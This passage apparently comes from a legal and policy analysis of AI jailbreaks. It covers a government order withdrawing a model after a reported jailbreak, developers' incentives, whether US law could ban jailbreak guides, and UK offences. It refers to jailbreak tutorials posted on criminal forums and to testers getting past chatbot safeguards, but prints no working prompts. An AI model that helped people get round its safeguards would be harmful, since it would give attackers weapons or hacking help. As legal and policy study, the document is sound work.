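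A researcher who wants a quick response therefore has a reason to go to the government first and describe the finding in alarming terms. Someone who opposes the release of powerful models has an even stronger reason. Outside experts can discourage exaggeration by checking the evidence, but they may be attacked for it. After Moussouris disputed the importance of Amazon's findings, the administration described her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios.

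### What rivals and developers gain or lose

If one jailbreak can get a product taken off sale, a competitor can profit by finding it. Anthropic told reporters that the same method probably worked on GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale throughout (Fortune, 2026). An Anthropic customer who needed a powerful model that fortnight had good reason to try OpenAI's.

Nothing published shows that Amazon had this motive. Amazon offers Anthropic's models through its cloud business, so the shutdown cost it sales as well. A company that tried the tactic would also take a risk, because rivals could look for jailbreaks in its models and would very likely find some. The GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tested. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

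The developer's incentives are mixed, though the threat of a shutdown does make good safeguards more valuable. Within 18 days Anthropic had built the new filter, opened its cyber channel, and promised round-the-clock monitoring of the channels for the most important reports. It also agreed to give the government earlier access to powerful models and to tell it about significant jailbreaks. Some of this continued earlier work, but the order, which followed a private report about a minor jailbreak, probably sped it up.

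But a company can also reduce the risk of a shutdown by learning less about its product or by keeping quiet. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might keep more models to themselves and become less willing to discuss weaknesses with the government (Ma 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). He noted that Anthropic's openness about the dangers of Mythos had not led to a good relationship with officials. Anthropic was already in conflict with the government, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Another developer might get gentler treatment, but it could not be sure of that without published rules.

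Security experts told Axios that companies afraid of punishment might also remove, in advance, the functions that defenders use to find and repair flaws. Chinese developers and state-backed hackers would be unlikely to do the same. American defenders could then have weaker tools than their attackers, which is the opposite of what the order was meant to achieve.

### A duty that doesn't punish reporting

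These problems come from how the government acted, and they don't rule out legal duties for developers. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. Its complaint about the June order was that the process was neither transparent nor based on technical facts.

A better rule would base liability on what the company did about a jailbreak, because almost every model has one. Australia is considering a similar offence, which depends on whether a company took reasonable steps. A developer would have a defence if it tested its safeguards, answered reports and made timely repairs, but not if it ignored or hid a report like Barton-Cooper's. Companies would then have a reason to look for flaws, since a record of reports received and problems fixed would help them in court.

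The regulator would also have to compare the jailbroken model with what attackers can already use. If GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 can do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 would not protect anyone. This test would make it harder for rivals to exploit the system, because a competitor whose own model could do the same work would gain nothing by reporting the jailbreak. The comparison takes time and requires access to several models, so the government would need its own testers, and perhaps an independent clearing house, to do it quickly.

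For most jailbreaks, the regulator could give the developer a deadline to fix the problem and let the model stay available until then. Anthropic's new filter was ready well within the 45 days that CERT/CC allows for software flaws, though Anthropic might have taken longer without the shutdown. The government would still need an emergency power for a universal jailbreak that gives the public new help with mass-casualty weapons. It could limit that power by requiring written reasons, a prompt outside review and an order no wider than the danger. For example, the order could switch off a particular function for all users instead of barring foreigners from the whole model.

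Even a well-designed duty would apply only to companies within the government's reach that still control their models. It could not affect downloaded copies of open-weight models or force the seller of Luciferus to add a filter. Stricter duties on hosted models might also send some customers to services like Luciferus.

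## Would a ban survive the First Amendment?

Any American ban on jailbreak guides would have to comply with the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. A guide is mostly text, so its publisher would raise this defence first. No US court is known to have ruled on a jailbreak guide. The law professor Eugene Volokh observed in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2004) that the Supreme Court had never squarely decided whether the Constitution protects speech that gives criminals useful information, and it still hasn't. Any prediction has to rest on cases about other subjects, including a murder manual, bomb recipes, the hydrogen bomb, encryption software and printable guns.

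### How courts test a law that restricts speech

A content-based law restricts speech because of its subject or message. A ban on explaining how to pick locks is content-based, while a ban on loudspeakers at night is content-neutral because it applies no matter what the speaker says.

Courts apply strict scrutiny to most content-based laws. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws pass. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy. Such a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden much more speech than necessary.

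The First Amendment gives little or no protection to a few old categories of speech, such as fraud, defamation, and speech integral to criminal conduct. The last is highly relevant to jailbreak guides and misuse instructions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception* describes how the Supreme Court revived it. Between 1991 and 2005, the justices never cited the leading case, decided in 1949, but they cited it six times in the years after 2006. Courts can strike down a whole law as overbroad if it forbids a lot of protected speech relative to the speech the government may punish.

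Recent Supreme Court decisions point in different directions. In 2025 the justices voted 6 to 3 to uphold a Texas law that makes pornography websites check visitors' ages. The majority used intermediate scrutiny because it considered the burden on adults' speech incidental, according to the National Constitution Center's *A look back at the Supreme Court in 2025*. The law firm Benesch's *Supreme Court 2025* (2026) notes that the Court used the same test to uphold a law on foreign-owned platforms, and concludes that the internet is now easier to regulate.

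But the government can't get the easier test just by calling speech conduct. Colorado forbade licensed counsellors to practise "conversion therapy" on minors, and Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the law. Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected that argument and held that the lower courts should have reviewed the law more strictly. A law that mostly regulates conduct still needs full review when the person in court has only spoken. The opinion gives the example of Paul Cohen, whom California charged with disturbing the peace when all he had done was wear a jacket displaying an obscene slogan against the draft (passage reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

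*Chiles* also limits two possible arguments for a jailbreak ban. The government can treat speech as part of a crime only if the speech has a close causal connection to a separate unlawful act. It also cannot combine several old exceptions into a new, broader one, so Congress could not create a category of "dangerous AI instructions" by pointing to past laws on nuclear data, digital locks and aiding criminals. The decision is less helpful to jailbreakers in another respect, because Colorado's law favoured one view of sexuality over another and a ban on jailbreak guides need not favour any opinion.

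### From Brandenburg to *Hit Man*

In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, told a rally in Ohio that the Klan might have to take revenge if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), holding that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

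A jailbreak guide would almost never meet the *Brandenburg* test, because it seldom urges anyone to do anything and a reader may not use it until months later. If *Brandenburg* protected instructions as fully as it protects advocacy, nearly every ban on guides would fail.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar a lawsuit against the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. Lawrence Horn had hired James Perry to kill Horn's former wife and their disabled son, whose medical settlement Horn hoped to inherit. Perry killed them and the boy's nurse in Maryland in 1993. He had bought the manual from Paladin and followed many of its instructions. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting murder.

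Paladin wanted a quick ruling that the First Amendment protected it whatever its motives, so it conceded that it had meant the book to help criminals and had known that some would use it to plan murders. The trial judge applied *Brandenburg* and ruled for Paladin. The appeals court reinstated the suit, reasoning that step-by-step instructions for murder are not abstract advocacy and that a person who deliberately helps a murderer is not immune just because the help consists of words.

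Paladin's concession of intent makes *Rice* a weaker precedent for a ban than it first appears. The judges thought a jury could also have inferred intent from the book's text and marketing, but they didn't need to rely on that. They also distinguished publishers that intend misuse from those that merely foresee it. The ruling binds federal courts in only five states, it concerned damages rather than prison, and Paladin settled in 1999 before trial.

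Paladin agreed to stop selling the book, but the text remained easy to find. The Berkman Center's *Volokh Speaks on Crime-Facilitating Speech* reports that a web search found about eight copies. Paladin had sold about 13,000 copies, and Volokh suspects that very few went to killers and many went to people who enjoyed imagining themselves as mercenaries. A prosecutor therefore can't prove a publisher's intent just by showing that a book describes crimes.

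### The law on bomb-making instructions

Before the *Rice* decision, Congress asked the Justice Department how far it could restrict bomb-making information. The department reported in April 1997 that anyone could get such information from books or the internet, and that some bombers had used it. It concluded that Congress could not simply ban publication, but could punish someone who teaches bomb-making intending that a listener use the lesson to commit a crime.

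The department proposed a narrower rule for people who know that a crime may follow but do not want it to. Anyone who publishes a book on explosives knows that some unknown reader might misuse it, so the department advised Congress to make knowledge sufficient for liability only when the speaker knows that a particular recipient plans a crime.

Congress followed this advice in 1999, when it passed what is now 18 U.S.C. § 842(p). The statute covers explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, and contains two offences. The first is to teach people how to make or use such a weapon, or to distribute information about it, intending that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech* quotes the second, which is to give the lesson or information to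 a person who the speaker knows intends to use it that way. Either offence can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Sherman Austin, who ran a website with information on bombs, was the first person prosecuted under the statute. He pleaded guilty in 2002, so no court had to decide whether the First Amendment protected him.

Section 842(p) may already apply to some jailbreak guides. A post containing a prompt that gets a model to explain bomb-making arguably distributes information "pertaining to" the manufacture of explosives, and would be a crime if the author intended a bombing. The wording fits less well for a universal jailbreak that never mentions weapons, and the statute doesn't cover a jailbreak that only helps with hacking. Congress could extend the statute, and a 1999 Senate bill that Volokh cites would have applied the same approach to information about illegal drugs.

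The Justice Department has drawn a similar line for software flaws. It won a conviction against Bret McDanel under the CFAA, the anti-hacking law, after he emailed his former employer's customers about a weakness in its messaging service. In 2003, it asked an appeals court to reverse that conviction. Volokh reports that the government argued that describing a flaw could violate the act only if the speaker meant to help people break in, and conceded that it had not shown this at trial. Under that reading, a researcher who wanted the vendor to fix the flaw would have committed no crime. This was a litigating position, and a later administration could abandon it.

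### Helping terrorists and helping with a particular crime

The law against material support for foreign terrorist organisations covers training and expert advice. A speaker can break it without intending to further violence, provided they know that the group is a designated terrorist organisation or engages in terrorism. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights group, wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party to settle disputes peacefully through international law. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the government could punish this teaching.

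The majority accepted that the law restricted the group because of what it planned to say, and reviewed the law strictly. But it gave considerable weight to the government's view that peaceful training could free a designated group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate. The ruling covers only speech coordinated with or directed by a designated group, so independent advocacy remains lawful even when it helps the group's cause.

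The United States designated Boko Haram a foreign terrorist organization in 2013 and its Islamic State-aligned faction in 2018, so anyone who trained Boko Haram's commanders to jailbreak models was probably already breaking the American law against giving such groups material support. That law would not cover a stranger whose public guide the commanders found for themselves.

*United States v. Hansen* (2023) shows how courts can uphold a loosely worded ban. Helaman Hansen made nearly $2 million by falsely promising foreigners U.S. citizenship through adult adoption. A jury convicted him under a law against encouraging or inducing people to live in the country illegally. An appeals court struck the law down as overbroad because those words might cover honest advice from a relative or lawyer.

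The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by 7 to 2. It read "encourages or induces" as old criminal-law terms for soliciting or facilitating an offence, both of which require intent to bring about a particular unlawful act. The First Amendment does not protect speech used this way. A court could interpret a vague jailbreak statute similarly, but the statute would then apply only to people with criminal intent, even if Congress had hoped to cover more. It is also uncertain whether someone who posts a prompt for thousands of strangers intends any particular unlawful act.

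### Stopping publication in advance

A prior restraint stops people from publishing something, usually through a court order or a licence requirement, rather than punishing them afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The order that stopped three MIT students from speaking about Boston's subway cards was also a prior restraint, although the judge who lifted it relied on the wording of the CFAA.

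The government won its best-known case about dangerous instructions, but the victory lasted only a few months. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had put the explanation together from public material and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even if a private citizen works it out.

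In March, Judge Robert Warren barred publication. He recognised that a mistaken order would violate the magazine's rights, but feared that mistakenly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear annihilation. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur with similar details. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

Because the appeal ended without a decision, the precedent is one trial judge's preliminary order. Few jailbreak cases would involve a danger as frightening as a hydrogen bomb. Even with that danger, the order worked only until someone outside the case published the same material, and a jailbreak can be copied far faster than a magazine article.

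Volokh disagrees with Warren's view that people could debate nuclear secrecy without the technical details. If officials insist that a secret is safe, he argues, a writer who merely claims to have discovered it persuades nobody, whereas publishing the details lets other scientists confirm the claim. He accepts that the harm might still justify suppression. A researcher who says that a model's safeguards fail also has to prove it, but an independent tester can often confirm the failure without publishing the prompt.

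In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider a proposal for the government to classify dangerous AI research as it does nuclear research. They conclude that this classification would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect that a licensing system for releasing AI models would have a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, because the procedure could include safeguards for developers.

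A compulsory embargo on jailbreak research would face the same objection as classification. If the United States copied China's rule and required researchers to get official permission before publishing an unfixed flaw, that requirement would be a prior restraint. Voluntary embargoes avoid this problem because they are private agreements, and the First Amendment restricts only the government.

### When software counts as speech

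In the 1990s, US export rules required a licence to publish strong encryption software online, and two professors challenged the rules in court. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, an appeals court opinion (Krause, 2026), reviews their cases.

Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code for his encryption method. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. In 1999 a divided appeals court in California held that Bernstein's source code was expression, because cryptographers use code to state their ideas precisely and check each other's work. The court expressed no view on object code, the version that a computer runs. A dissenting judge considered source code a tool for building an encryption machine. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

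In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court went further and treated all source code as protected speech. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also makes machines do things, the court chose intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is the most useful of these cases to the government. Eric Corley's hacker magazine posted DeCSS, a program that removed copy protection from DVDs. Film studios sued under the DMCA, the law on digital locks. The appeals court in New York accepted that programmers can communicate through source code and object code, but upheld an order against posting DeCSS or linking to sites that offered it. It reasoned that the law targeted the program's ability to unlock a DVD, not the ideas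 the code conveyed. The court distinguished software from a recipe or a blueprint, which does nothing until someone reads it, understands it and decides to act.

The appeals court in Washington supported this approach in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024). Matthew Green, a computer scientist, wanted to publish a book on security research, and Andrew Huang, an inventor, wanted to sell a device for editing protected video. They argued that the DMCA was invalid in all its applications because it prevented too much lawful speech. The court rejected that argument and held that the system of official exemptions was not a prior restraint. The case did not establish that Congress can ban a book about breaking digital locks. At an earlier stage, the government agreed that Green's book would not violate the law.

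### The printable-gun ruling

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making guns on a 3D printer. A 2018 New Jersey law makes it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program" a printer to make a gun or gun part. The company sued, and in February 2026 a unanimous panel of the appeals court that covers New Jersey ruled against it.

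Krause, who wrote the opinion, held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. She rejected the comparison of code to a musical score because playing music is always expressive and running a program often isn't. She also argued that an act doesn't become speech just because someone could learn from it. Her example, borrowed from the scholar Orin Kerr, is that robbing a bank would be an effective way to teach bank robbery.

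The company lost because its complaint did not explain what each type of file did or communicated. The company had refused a chance to add those facts. The court therefore never decided whether files for printing a gun are speech, or whether New Jersey's law would survive if they are. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) interprets the result as improving technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, but says the improvement depends on how expressive judges find the code.

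The panel also rejected the argument that the law was too vague, reasoning that a jury can decide, as a question of fact, whether a particular file can program a printer to make a gun. The same reasoning could support a ban on jailbreaks that "work", but whether a jailbreak works would be harder to establish. The same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, or stop working after the developer changes a filter. A careful statute would have to specify the model, the date, and how reliably the prompt must succeed.

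The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue that the ruling conflicts with *Junger*. They say that what code does should affect how strictly a court reviews a law, not whether the First Amendment applies at all. New Jersey initially chose not to respond, but it filed its opposition on November 25 after the Court requested a response. The Supreme Court's docket (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026) showed no decision in early December. If the justices take the case, their ruling could also determine how courts treat jailbreak prompts.

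### Is a prompt speech or a tool?

A jailbreak prompt is a hard case because it shares features with both Green's book and Corley's program. It is usually ordinary prose that anyone can read, so it looks more like speech than source code does. But a user can paste it into a chatbot without reading it, and the model responds within seconds.

The printable-gun ruling lists the facts that a court should examine. They give mixed results for a published prompt.

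| What the court examines | Reason to treat the prompt as speech | Reason to treat it as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Technical form | Most prompts are in ordinary language | Some are strings of characters that mean nothing to a person |
| How people use it | Researchers study the wording to see why a safeguard failed | Other users only paste it |
| Who is communicating with whom | The author publishes it to human readers | The reader passes it on to a machine |
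| Purpose | It can prove or explain a weakness | It can unlock the model for any request |
| What it conveys | The wording may reveal how the safeguard works | It may convey nothing that the user needs to understand |

The government would rely on an earlier decision from the New York court about a program that signaled when to buy and sell investments. Customers were supposed to follow the signals mechanically, and the court held that the First Amendment did not protect that use. As Krause explains, the court later added in *Corley* that a brief human action, such as a click, does not turn a program's function into speech. Copying and pasting a prompt is similarly brief.

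The publisher would reply that the harm still depends on human decisions, because after the prompt has worked, the user must ask for something dangerous, understand the answer and carry it out. A bomb recipe also has to be understood and carried out, and courts treat recipes as speech. This reply is convincing for a prompt that unlocks information, but weaker for one that makes an AI agent break into a computer by itself, because the user may have nothing left to decide after pasting it.

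Context would probably settle many cases. A prompt quoted in an article that explains why it worked has a clear expressive use, while an automated jailbreaking tool is much closer to DeCSS. A general explanation without a prompt is speech under any of these theories. Volokh argues similarly that a plain-language description of software is dangerous precisely because it communicates with people, so a government that restricts it cannot claim to be regulating a machine.

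There is a separate dispute over whether the First Amendment protects the model's answers. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks it probably does, largely because users have a right to receive information. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that the answers are nobody's protected speech.

### Where Volokh would allow limits

Volokh groups bomb recipes, leaked passwords and reports of security flaws together as crime-facilitating speech, which can help someone commit a crime whatever the speaker intends. Most such speech also has lawful uses, and he thinks courts should protect it unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies.

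Volokh's examples of lawful uses include a report that anyone with a Bic pen could open Kryptonite bicycle locks. The company first issued a bland statement about its locks' value as a deterrent. After the details spread, it offered free replacements and expected to send out more than 100,000. Volokh himself had published the three commands that let certain users of HP 3000 computers take over much of the system, because he thought managers wouldn't otherwise believe the danger. He admits he has never been sure he was right to do it.

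He also argues that if experts may publish any flaw they find and none reports a serious one, the public has some reason to trust the product. Their silence is little evidence of safety when the law forbids such reports.

Volokh would let the government punish someone who gives information to one person or a small group knowing they are likely to use it for crime. He would also allow restrictions on information that has almost no lawful use, such as other people's passwords. Finally, he would allow restrictions on information that could cause extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it has lawful uses.

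Volokh is wary of making the author's purpose decisive. Two people can publish the same text, one to help criminals and the other to warn the public, and a criminal can use either copy. Jurors would have to guess each author's purpose, and the risk of a wrong guess could silence people with good motives. This is a fair criticism of a ban based on intent as policy, but courts have been more willing than Volokh to rely on intent. His proposals are not law, although Bambauer and Volokh note that the majority in *Chiles* cited his work on speech integral to unlawful conduct.

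### An intent ban would probably stand

Congress could create an intent ban by adding jailbreaks to § 842(p). It would then be a crime to distribute a jailbreak intending that someone use it for a serious federal crime, or to give one to a person known to be planning such a crime. *Rice*, *Hansen* and the 1997 report support this approach.

Private coaching is the easiest case to prosecute. A trainer who shows a would-be bomber how to get around a chatbot's refusals knows who will use the lesson and for what purpose. The coaching is closely connected to a separate crime, as *Chiles* requires, and would also fall under Volokh's first exception.

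The law is less certain for public posts. *Hansen* concerned help with a particular unlawful act, and Paladin had conceded its intent. A defendant who posted a jailbreak publicly could argue that a general hope of misuse is too remote from any crime. Prosecutors would have a better chance if the author named the intended crime or posted the guide where people were organising one. The Russian-speaking criminal Trim, for example, posted his Claude tutorial on a criminal forum. It would be much harder to prove that Pliny the Liberator wants readers to commit crimes.

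The ban would probably fail if, instead of intent, Congress required only that the publisher knew or should have known that some reader might misuse the guide. Security researchers know this about every flaw they publish, so the rule could cover their work too. A court might save the statute by reading an intent requirement into it, as in *Hansen*, but if the wording clearly ruled out that reading, the court would probably strike the provision down as overbroad.

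### A weapons ban might stand if Congress kept it narrow

A weapons ban would apply regardless of the publisher's intent, so the government could not rely on *Rice* or *Hansen*. A court that treated the prompt as speech would apply strict scrutiny, because officials would have to look at what the text enables readers to learn.

The government could easily show that preventing mass murder is a compelling interest. It would also have to show that the publications it wants to ban contribute to the danger. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies did not prove that the games caused harm. The GAO's tests of chatbots would help the government's case, but they did not measure uplift. The *Humanitarian Law Project* decision suggests that judges would accept some uncertainty in terrorism cases.

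Tailoring would be the harder part. A defendant could say that Congress should first have required developers to fix their safeguards, or that anyone can get the same help from an open-weight model. To answer these objections, the statute would need most of the following limits:

- It covers working prompts and automated tools, but not explanations of why safeguards fail.
- It applies only if the jailbreak gives substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon that readers could not get from other available models or sources.
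- The prosecution must prove that the publisher knew this.
- Researchers may send the full details to the developer, the government and other qualified researchers.
- For a hosted model, the ban on a particular jailbreak ends once the developer has blocked it, unless it still works on another model.

With these limits, the ban would probably survive for automated tools and might well survive for ready-made prompts. The ban resembles Volokh's exception for extraordinary harm, and a court that saw the prompt as a tool would apply intermediate scrutiny, as in *Corley*. But the Supreme Court has never upheld a law that makes it a crime, without proof of criminal intent, to publish technical information that a private person obtained lawfully, so this prediction is much less certain than the one about an intent ban.

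A court would probably strike down a ban that covered general explanations of jailbreaks. Such a ban would suppress discussion that researchers need to build better safeguards, and the government could protect the public by banning only the working prompt. A ban on a jailbreak for an open-weight model might never expire, and a court would want strong evidence that readers still could not get the same help elsewhere.

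Prosecutors might also want a court order to stop a weapons jailbreak before publication. They would need evidence about that particular jailbreak, such as a test showing that it gives novices new and immediate help with a pathogen. They would also have to find the author and get a judge to act before the jailbreak was published. Once it had spread, a court would have less reason to silence one publisher, a problem the government faced in the *Progressive* case.

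### A general ban would fall

A ban on publishing any jailbreak would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny. It would punish people for explaining how to make a chatbot swear or write a murder scene, which the government has no compelling interest in preventing. It would also cover academic papers, news reports that quote a prompt, and warnings to customers about a weak product. The ban would restrict so much more protected speech than dangerous speech that a court could strike down the whole law without waiting for a defendant whose own speech was protected.

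Supporters could try to avoid this result by copying the DMCA. Congress would ban the supply of technology designed to bypass AI safeguards, and the government would argue that, as in *Corley* and *Green*, it was regulating what the technology did. Courts might accept this argument for software that attacks models automatically, especially if Congress could show that such software caused serious harm. They would be less likely to accept it for an essay or a paragraph of prose, because under *Chiles* the government cannot reclassify text as conduct by giving it a technical name.

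Even intermediate scrutiny requires an important government interest. Protecting copyright was enough in *Corley*, but a developer's wish to stop its model from telling rude jokes probably would not be. If Congress put automated tools and written guides in separate clauses, a court could strike down the clause on guides and leave the other in force.

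## What United Kingdom law already forbids

UK law punishes people for possessing or spreading some kinds of dangerous information, even if they never wanted anyone to commit a crime. None of the offences mentions jailbreaks, and no British court seems to have applied one to a jailbreak guide. Whether an offence applies depends mostly on what the guide helps readers do. Parliament has dealt most directly with guides to making child abuse images, and terrorism law covers most guides written for terrorists. A general-purpose jailbreak is much harder to fit into the existing offences.

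### The main offences

The table gives the law in England and Wales and the maximum prison sentence in the Crown Court, which tries serious cases. All the offences are in force except perhaps the last.

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | Defences | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 54 | Giving or receiving training in firearms, explosives, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or inviting someone to receive it | The prosecution need not prove a terrorist purpose | The defendant acted wholly for a purpose other than terrorism | Life |
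| Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Collecting, possessing or viewing online information likely to be useful to a terrorist | The defendant knew what kind of information it was | Reasonable excuse, which includes journalism and academic research | 15 years |
| Terrorism Act 2006, section 2 | Distributing a terrorist publication, or possessing one in order to distribute it | Intent to encourage or assist terrorism, or recklessness about doing so | In some encouragement cases, the defendant clearly did not endorse the material | 15 years |
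| Serious Crime Act 2007, sections 44 to 46 | Doing something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, even if nobody commits it | Intent (44), belief that a particular crime will happen (45), or belief that one or more of several crimes will happen (46) | The defendant acted reasonably | Usually the same as for the crime itself |
| Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3A | Making, adapting, supplying or obtaining a tool for computer crime | Intent that someone use it for such a crime or, for a supplier, belief that someone is likely to | None in the section | 2 years |
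| Serious Crime Act 2015, section 69 | Possessing advice or guidance on sexually abusing children | The prosecution need not prove a criminal purpose | Legitimate reason, justified ignorance of the contents, or prompt disposal of an unrequested item | 3 years |
| Sexual Offences Act 2003, new section 46A | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for creating child abuse images | A supplier or possessor need not intend to create images | Justified ignorance, prompt disposal of an unrequested item, crime prevention, and certain official work | 5 years |

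Section 54 covers training made available to the public, so a published guide can count. Under both sections of the 2000 Act, a defendant only has to produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it. For the new image-tool offence, the defendant has to prove the defence.

### Information useful to a terrorist

A person can break section 58 by downloading a bomb manual out of curiosity. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected a literal reading of the section in *R v G* and *R v J* (2009), two appeals it decided together. That reading would also have covered a railway timetable, because a bomber might find one useful.

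G was a prisoner with paranoid schizophrenia who had collected information about explosives and drawn up a plan to attack a Territorial Army centre. He said he had done it to provoke the prison staff. The Lords held that information falls under section 58 only if its very nature is to give practical help to a terrorist. This excludes ordinary maps and timetables but can include information on where to get explosives, even though a bank robber might also want it. The Lords also held that an excuse must be objectively reasonable, and that G's wish to provoke prison staff did not meet that test even though he was mentally ill.

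Terence Brown, the defendant in *R v Brown* (2011), sold discs over the internet for profit. They contained a version of the *Anarchist Cookbook*, with instructions for making bombs and other weapons. A jury convicted him, and he received a three-year sentence. He relied on his right to free expression, but the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions. British publishers of dangerous instructions therefore can't count on the free-expression argument that protects many American publishers.

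Parliament added the protection for journalists and academic researchers to section 58 in 2019. The protection does not mention hobbyists or independent security researchers, who would have to persuade a jury that their excuse was reasonable.

A universal jailbreak is more like a timetable than a bomb manual, because it contains no information about attacks and many people use jailbreaks for harmless purposes. A prompt that only gets a model to explain bomb-making is harder to classify.

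### Hall's review of AI and terrorism law

Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined seven ways terrorists might misuse AI and concluded in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) that existing law on help with attacks is broad. A person who consults a chatbot while intending an attack is already preparing for terrorism, which is an offence under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006. Someone without that intent who obtains attack instructions from a chatbot can still commit an offence under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000.

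Hall also thought section 58 could cover possession of a model specially adapted to give attack-planning information. The user would still have to question the model, but Hall saw no reason for that to matter. The same reasoning might apply to a prompt written only to extract bomb-making instructions, though a court might resist the comparison because the prompt, unlike the adapted model, doesn't contain the dangerous knowledge.

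Hall found several limits to terrorism law. Receiving terrorist training is an offence, but he doubted that a person who learns from an ordinary chatbot has received training from anyone. Urging a chatbot to commit an attack is not a terrorism offence, because a chatbot isn't a person. If a chatbot radicalises someone in a private conversation, its developer will rarely have committed a terrorism offence.

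Hall comes closest to discussing jailbreaking in his comments on "moderation evasion", by which he meant using AI to get terrorist material past social media platforms' filters. He did not think evading moderation was inherently wrong, let alone criminal, because companies set their own standards, some of which may be objectionable. His example was a platform that suppressed criticism of Russia. AI safeguards also reflect company policy and block some lawful requests, so Hall's argument counts against a blanket offence of bypassing AI safeguards.

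If Parliament wanted a new offence, Hall favoured one covering AI tools designed for terrorism, which would work like the existing law on hacking tools. It would apply even if the prosecution could not connect the maker or supplier with a particular user. Because it would be so hard to prove that a tool was designed for terrorism, he suggested instead targeting AI designed to stir up hatred over race, religion or sexuality. An offence of that kind would not cover a jailbreak for weapons advice.

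Hall also explained why an offence based on intent could apply too widely. English criminal law can treat a person who is virtually certain of a result as intending it. The developer of a model with millions of users may be virtually certain that someone will generate terrorist material with it. Someone who writes a very popular jailbreak may be equally certain of this, without wanting it to happen.

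### Helping other people to commit crimes

The Serious Crime Act 2007 could apply to many kinds of guide because it covers help with almost any offence. Hall describes it as complicated and rarely used, and would like Parliament to replace it with something simpler.

Section 44 requires intent, and the Act provides that a person does not intend to assist a crime merely because the assistance was foreseeable. This protects a researcher who knows that some reader might misuse a paper but hopes nobody will. Section 45 applies to people who believe that the crime will happen and that their act will help, even if they do not want it to happen.

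Section 45 is potentially very broad when prosecutors combine it with section 58. Suppose someone posts a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb, and expects curious readers to try the prompt. A reader who saves the explanation without a reasonable excuse commits an offence under section 58. Because the author believed that readers would do this, he or she may have committed an offence too, even though nobody involved wanted a bombing. The US statute on bomb-making instructions would not apply, because it requires a link to an intended crime of violence.

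In a similar example, Hall says that a person who creates an AI system to write bomb manuals, believing that someone will use it for that, could be guilty of assisting a section 58 offence. He warns that combining offences in this way risks criminalising too much, because section 58 already applies long before any attack. Parliament recognised this danger when it excluded several Terrorism Act 2006 offences from section 45, but it did not exclude section 58.

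An author could argue in their defence that publication was reasonable. The court would consider the seriousness of the expected crime and the author's purpose, among other things. Someone who published because a developer had ignored a private warning would have a better case than someone who wanted attention. Hall thought it hard to predict how courts would apply the defence to AI, and a researcher deciding whether to publish has almost no case law to consult.

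Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act covers the supply of hacking tools, which it calls "articles". An article can be data as well as a program, so a prompt stored on a computer could count. The supplier need only believe that someone is *likely* to use the article for a computer crime, whereas section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 requires a belief that someone *will* commit the crime. A prompt that gets a model to write code for breaking into computers could therefore fall under section 3A if its author expected criminals to use it. The Fraud Act 2006 has a similar offence for tools used in fraud, with a maximum sentence of ten years.

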